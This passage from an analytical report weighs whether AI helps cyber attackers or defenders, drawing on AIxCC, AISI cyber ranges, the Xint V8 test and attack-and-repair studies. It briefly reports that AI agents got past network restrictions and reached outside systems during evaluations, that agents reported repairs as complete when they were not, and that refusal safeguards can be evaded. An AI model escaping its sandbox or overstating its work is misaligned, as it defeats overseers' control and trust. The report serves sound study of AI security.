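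Ada Logics' work after the final is a more practical model because the company checked every finding before reporting it and, in several cases, included a patch. Woeste suggests that future systems should also read a project's documentation to learn what counts as a security flaw in that project. Automatic patches need the same care because they can pass every test and still be wrong.

A fix protects users only once it is installed. When maintainers fix a shared library, they change only their own copy of the code. A Linux distribution or equipment maker then has to put the new version into its product, and the organisation that runs the product has to install the update. Copy Fail shows how slow this can be even for a famous flaw. Theori reported it on 23 March 2026, and Linux's developers had a fix in the main code nine days later. Theori published the flaw and a working attack on 29 April,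 four weeks after the fix, but Halfacree, in *Researchers Warn of an Easily-Exploitable Privilege Escalation Vuln in Linux*, reported that many distributions were still unpatched. By 1 May, the US cybersecurity agency CISA had listed the flaw as one that attackers were using, according to Borecraft (2026), a small technology site. Users of the Linux system built into Windows had to wait for Microsoft's own update, due on 12 May.

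Operators of critical infrastructure are often at the end of this chain. Many run old or heavily customised equipment, on which patches are hard to test and sometimes impossible to install. They have also been slow to adopt the finalists' tools. In May 2026 Theori had agreements with "fewer than five" such organisations to look for flaws, and Nighswander called progress "really slow". Some operators did not understand how the tools would work on their systems, others thought their own security staff were enough, and some were interested but could not get permission.

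Trail of Bits has had more success with medical devices. Working with the US Department of Health and Human Services, it built a new system to examine firmware, the software inside a device. Firmware usually comes as machine code, without the readable source code that AIxCC provided. Michael Brown, an engineer at the firm, told Cybersecurity Dive that the project had fixed many vulnerabilities, though he gave no number. He credited close work with hospitals and their suppliers. Suppliers matter because usually only they can provide a fix for a device, and hospitals can then plan when to install it.

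Carney argues that repairing open-source code will help even companies that refuse to take part, because their products contain so much of it. This is true if they keep those products up to date. But publishing a repair can put equipment that nobody updates at greater risk, because attackers can compare the old and new code to find the flaw.

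## Tests of newer models and the balance between attack and defence

Controlled tests can measure how often AI succeeds, unlike the searches of real software, none of which included a full count of failures. In a controlled test, the tester chooses the target in advance and records each attempt. Most tests in 2026 give a single model a general-purpose agent program, whereas the AIxCC finalists built large systems around several models. Some tests require a whole intrusion, from initial access to control of a network, while AIxCC required a crash and a patch.

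CyberGym, a benchmark from 2025, is an early example of the simpler kind of test. A model receives a project's code and a description of a known flaw, and has to write an input that triggers it. The best models now solve too many of these tasks for the scores to separate them. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 triggered 201 of 209 known memory errors (96%) in a comparable set, although it also had diagnostic output from the crashes. Another drawback of using public flaws is that a model may have seen the published fix during training.

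### One flaw in V8

In *The falling cost of a hack*, Theori's Xint brand tried to measure what it now costs an ordinary attacker to find a serious flaw. Xint gave seven publicly available models the same target, a critical flaw in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Xint says the flaw was not in the models' training data. The best early attempt ran for 25 hours, cost $350 and failed. A later model found the flaw in 13 minutes for $4.24.

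Xint's summary puts the failure eight months before the success, but in the accompanying text the gap is only four months, as the flaw could not be found in May, was found for $43 in July and was found for $4 in September. The drop from $43 to $4 is a fairer measure of the fall in price than an 80-fold drop from $350, because the $350 attempt failed and nobody knows what a success would have cost at that point.

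Even that depends on how many times each model tried and what hints it had, and Xint's public summary gives neither. If the successful model finds the flaw in one run out of ten, and failed runs cost the same, finding it costs about $42 on average. In Anthropic's OpenBSD search, the gap between the cost of the successful run and the cost of the whole search was far wider. Hints matter just as much, because telling a model which part of V8 to read would remove most of the work. Both Copy Fail and Big Sleep's first find started from a strong hint.

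Xint has a commercial interest in this result because it sells protection against the attackers it describes, and one flaw is a tiny sample. But the result may weaken another of the firm's sales arguments. In an April article titled "The Frontier Isn't the Model", Xint argued that having a good-enough model with good tools matters more than having the best model. If the tools stayed the same throughout the V8 experiment, the improvement came from the models.

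### A simulated company network

The best evidence on whole intrusions comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. It builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model starts with limited access and must reach a set goal. One range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and a built-in attack route of 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it.

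AISI then built Zero Energy, its hardest range so far, with stronger security and no planted route. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI built it over five months with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The results came out on 1 December.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
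|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

Three conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which would otherwise block many requests of this kind. No security team was watching the network. And a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also stresses. The lack of defenders is probably the most important difference, because a competent team would have many chances to notice an intruder experimenting inside a company network for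 15 hours, though plenty of companies have no such team. The setup error makes it unclear whether the models would have succeeded from the intended starting point. But if GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start, the error cannot explain why the newer models succeeded where Sol failed.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) compares three models from one company on the same network, with success ranging from none of the runs to all of them. This comparison is the test's main addition to AIxCC, where no team ran the same system with a stronger and a weaker model. The Astra models also had to use weaknesses to take control of a network, whereas an AIxCC system could stop once it had caused a crash. However, 12 successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78% (at 95% confidence), and the result covers only this one network. The test also provides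 no evidence about repair.

Other tests show a less abrupt change. The security firm Irregular ran GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on challenges involving real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success rose from 14% for Sol to 63% for Astra on the easy challenges, and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones. Neither model solved any in the top "Elite" category. Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, so Irregular's labels may not match what is difficult for a model. On the firm's separate test of complete attack scenarios, the average success rate rose from 27% to 59%. These gains are large, but Zero Energy alone would suggest a wider gap, because it makes Sol look almost unskilled and Astra almost unlimited.

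### Attack and repair on the same flaws

In an October 2026 study, Heldt and colleagues tested more directly which side AI helps by having models attack and repair the same flaws in five non-public software environments. Four involved flaws the researchers had investigated themselves, including some they had privately reported but that were still unpatched. The fifth was a protocol variant they built for the study. Models had up to three hours for each attempt. Grading programs, not language models, scored each attempt from 0 to 1, and a repair had to keep the software working.

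Scores were higher for repair in two environments and for attack in three. In two of those three, no system earned any points for repair. The averages for each system vary even more.

| Model | Attack score | Repair score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.59 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| OpenAI model through its cyber-access programme | 0.13 | 0.20 |
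| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.04 | 0.22 |

Four of the seven systems have similar repair scores, between 0.20 and 0.23, while their attack scores range from 0.04 to 0.60. Whether a system seems to favour defence therefore depends mostly on its attack score. The two scores are also based on different criteria, so a gap of 0.1 between them has no exact meaning.

The same pattern appears in the set of 209 known memory errors, where the researchers counted plain successes. GPT-5.3-Codex triggered 161 of the errors and repaired 175. GPT-5.5, running in the same agent program, triggered 201 and repaired 178, so the advantage moved from repair to attack. Claude Opus 4.7 triggered 167 and repaired 120. It triggered all 20 use-after-free errors, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released, and repaired 11.

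Both counts used lenient criteria. An attack only had to reproduce the original failure, and a repair only had to compile and stop that failure, with no check that the program still worked correctly. Zhang and colleagues found that many AIxCC patches that met this kind of standard were wrong, so the true repair rates are probably lower. On cryptographic tasks, by contrast, repair succeeded much more often than attack in both environments tested, so the balance may vary by type of flaw.

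In a further experiment in the study, attacking and defending agents took turns on the same software, and the attacker could read each patch before responding. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender changed the code first. But a round also counted as a win for the attacker if the patch failed to compile or broke the program, and the researchers examined only five rounds closely enough to check what had happened to the patch. The result is strong evidence that these agents rarely produced a complete repair, but much weaker evidence that attackers can get around a good one.

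Where a defender had stopped the original attack, the researchers tried others, and at least one worked in 92 of 524 cases (18%). In some of those cases, the repair was only half finished. The agents were also poor judges of their own work. Of the 12 repairs in the non-public environments that an agent reported as complete and whose score was known, nine earned less than full marks.

Heldt and colleagues chose software they knew well and models that had done well on earlier security tests, and they warn against treating the results as typical. But their study, unlike AIxCC, included an opponent that keeps attacking after the patch.

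### The case for each side

Skill at finding flaws helps both attackers and defenders. DARPA argues that defenders can benefit more. They have the source code, often before anyone outside has seen it. Once they adopt an automatic repair, it can protect every user who installs it. The finalists also published their systems, so maintainers can use the methods without buying a commercial product.

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, takes the opposite view. He argues that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, so automated defences will struggle to keep pace (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). For example, a hospital has to test a patch before letting an agent install it, because a faulty patch could cut off access to its records, while an attacker can act without waiting because little is lost if the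 agent crashes a machine.

Attackers also need only one way in, and cheap models let more people look for it. But an intrusion usually takes several steps, and defenders can stop it by blocking or noticing any of them. Flaws can also run out. Five groups recently found the same long-standing flaw in nginx, and in such cases the first group to report the flaw can get it fixed before the others use it. These advantages for defenders are greatest in software that many people examine and somebody maintains.

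Access to source code probably gives defenders less of an advantage than DARPA supposes. Attackers can read open-source code too, and they may not need to. XBOW, which sells automated attack testing, found that GPT-5.5 was better at finding flaws in web applications without the source code than GPT-5 was with it. Johnson (2026), in *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking*, reports that interacting with the running application mattered more than having the code. Defenders can also test a running application, and can do so more thoroughly with the owner's permission.

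Late patching is a harder problem. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) points out that much of the harm from hacking comes from N-days, flaws that are already public but that many users have not yet patched. If AI shortens the time from patch to working attack, organisations that patch slowly could be worse off for a while.

Defenders can avoid this gap by catching flaws before release. AIxCC's delta tasks resemble that situation, and they gave the best evidence that the finalists could beat ordinary fuzzing. If a project checks every proposed change this way, users don't have to install fixes for the flaws it catches. But this doesn't help with old code in equipment already in use.

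The record of actual attacks does not yet clearly favour attackers or defenders. In September 2026, Martin wrote that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates with no comparable rise in attacks. Two months later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, and said that none of the weaknesses involved were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were gaining speed, scale and persistence at lower cost, largely by combining hacking frameworks with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Finding more zero-days would have done little for these victims, who needed to fix known weaknesses. In *Cyber chief* (2026), the NCSC warned of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure in the UK within two years.

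Security firms disagree about which attacker to plan for. Xint says it is the typical one, with an off-the-shelf model and a credit card. AISLE's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* argues that the best-funded attacker sets the standard a defence must meet, so tools that raise everyone's minimum only start an arms race. Both firms have products to sell. The NCSC's account of recent attacks fits Xint's view better, though a defence ministry would be unwise to rely on that view.

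AIxCC cannot settle the dispute. Its scoring favoured patches, so teams had a strong incentive to focus on repair. The organisers chose the scoring weights to encourage useful tools, and the weights do not measure how much harm a flaw does or a patch prevents. No team attacked another team's repairs with knowledge of the patch, and no user had to install a patch. The finalists' results therefore show what defenders' tools can do when no attacker responds to them.

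### Testing models and controlling access

One practical lesson for AI safety is to test a model with the tools that people will use with it. Johnson describes an Anthropic experiment on 15 open-source projects in which agents working separately found 21 vulnerabilities using about 6.5 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes). A coordinated group used about four times as many tokens, 27 million, and found 266 vulnerabilities, nearly 13 times as many. A developer that tested only the separate agents would badly underestimate what its model could do for a well-organised attacker.

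Such tests need secure environments. Martin reports that during 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real outside systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. In the July incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI's agents also used previously unknown flaws to get past network restrictions. AIxCC limited its systems' internet access too, but they had little reason to try to bypass the limits, given their tasks.

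Results also go out of date quickly. AISI tracks how long a human expert would need for the security tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this task length doubled every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Task length would grow almost threefold in a year at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second. Zero Energy took five months to build and was solved the first time AISI used it. An annual contest, let alone a two-year one like AIxCC, is too slow to guide decisions about releasing new models.

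Developers have responded by limiting who can use the most capable systems and giving defenders access first. The Hacker News' *Google, Anthropic, and OpenAI Unveil Cyber AI Models, Safeguards, and Access Programs* (2026) reports that Google launched a model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, for trusted defenders. For models on wider release, the developers rely on refusals. OpenAI says Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its tests of attempts to get around the cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in 12 still gets through, and a determined attacker can try many times. OpenAI also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky.

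Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit how long these measures can work. AISI finds that they trail closed models in cyber skill by four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Users can easily bypass the models' safeguards, and nobody can withdraw access. Low prices partly make up for weaker skill, because an attacker can afford many more runs. "They come from behind and leapfrog the big frontier model," Albert Ziegler, XBOW's head of AI, told Johnson. In the study by Heldt and colleagues, GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, almost matched Claude Opus 5 at attack and did better at repair.

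Even if restricting access is likely to give defenders only about half a year, it is still worthwhile, provided they use the time. The companies that write widely used software should get access first, because they can find flaws and fix them in the software itself. Infrastructure operators also need early warning, but they have been slow to adopt the AIxCC tools, which suggests that access alone will not be enough.

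Publishing the finalists' systems seems less risky than publishing a very capable model. The systems are built for projects that somebody has already prepared for testing, and they produce crashes and patches, which are more useful to a maintainer than to an intruder. An attacker could remove the patching parts and substitute a newer model, and RoboDuck's design makes that substitution easy. The NCSC's account of recent attacks includes this kind of reuse, with attackers using frameworks originally made for testing an organisation's own defences. But those frameworks act directly against live networks, which no AIxCC system did. By late 2026 an attacker could also get much of the same ability from a general-purpose agent, so withholding the finalists' code would mainly have kept it from maintainers.
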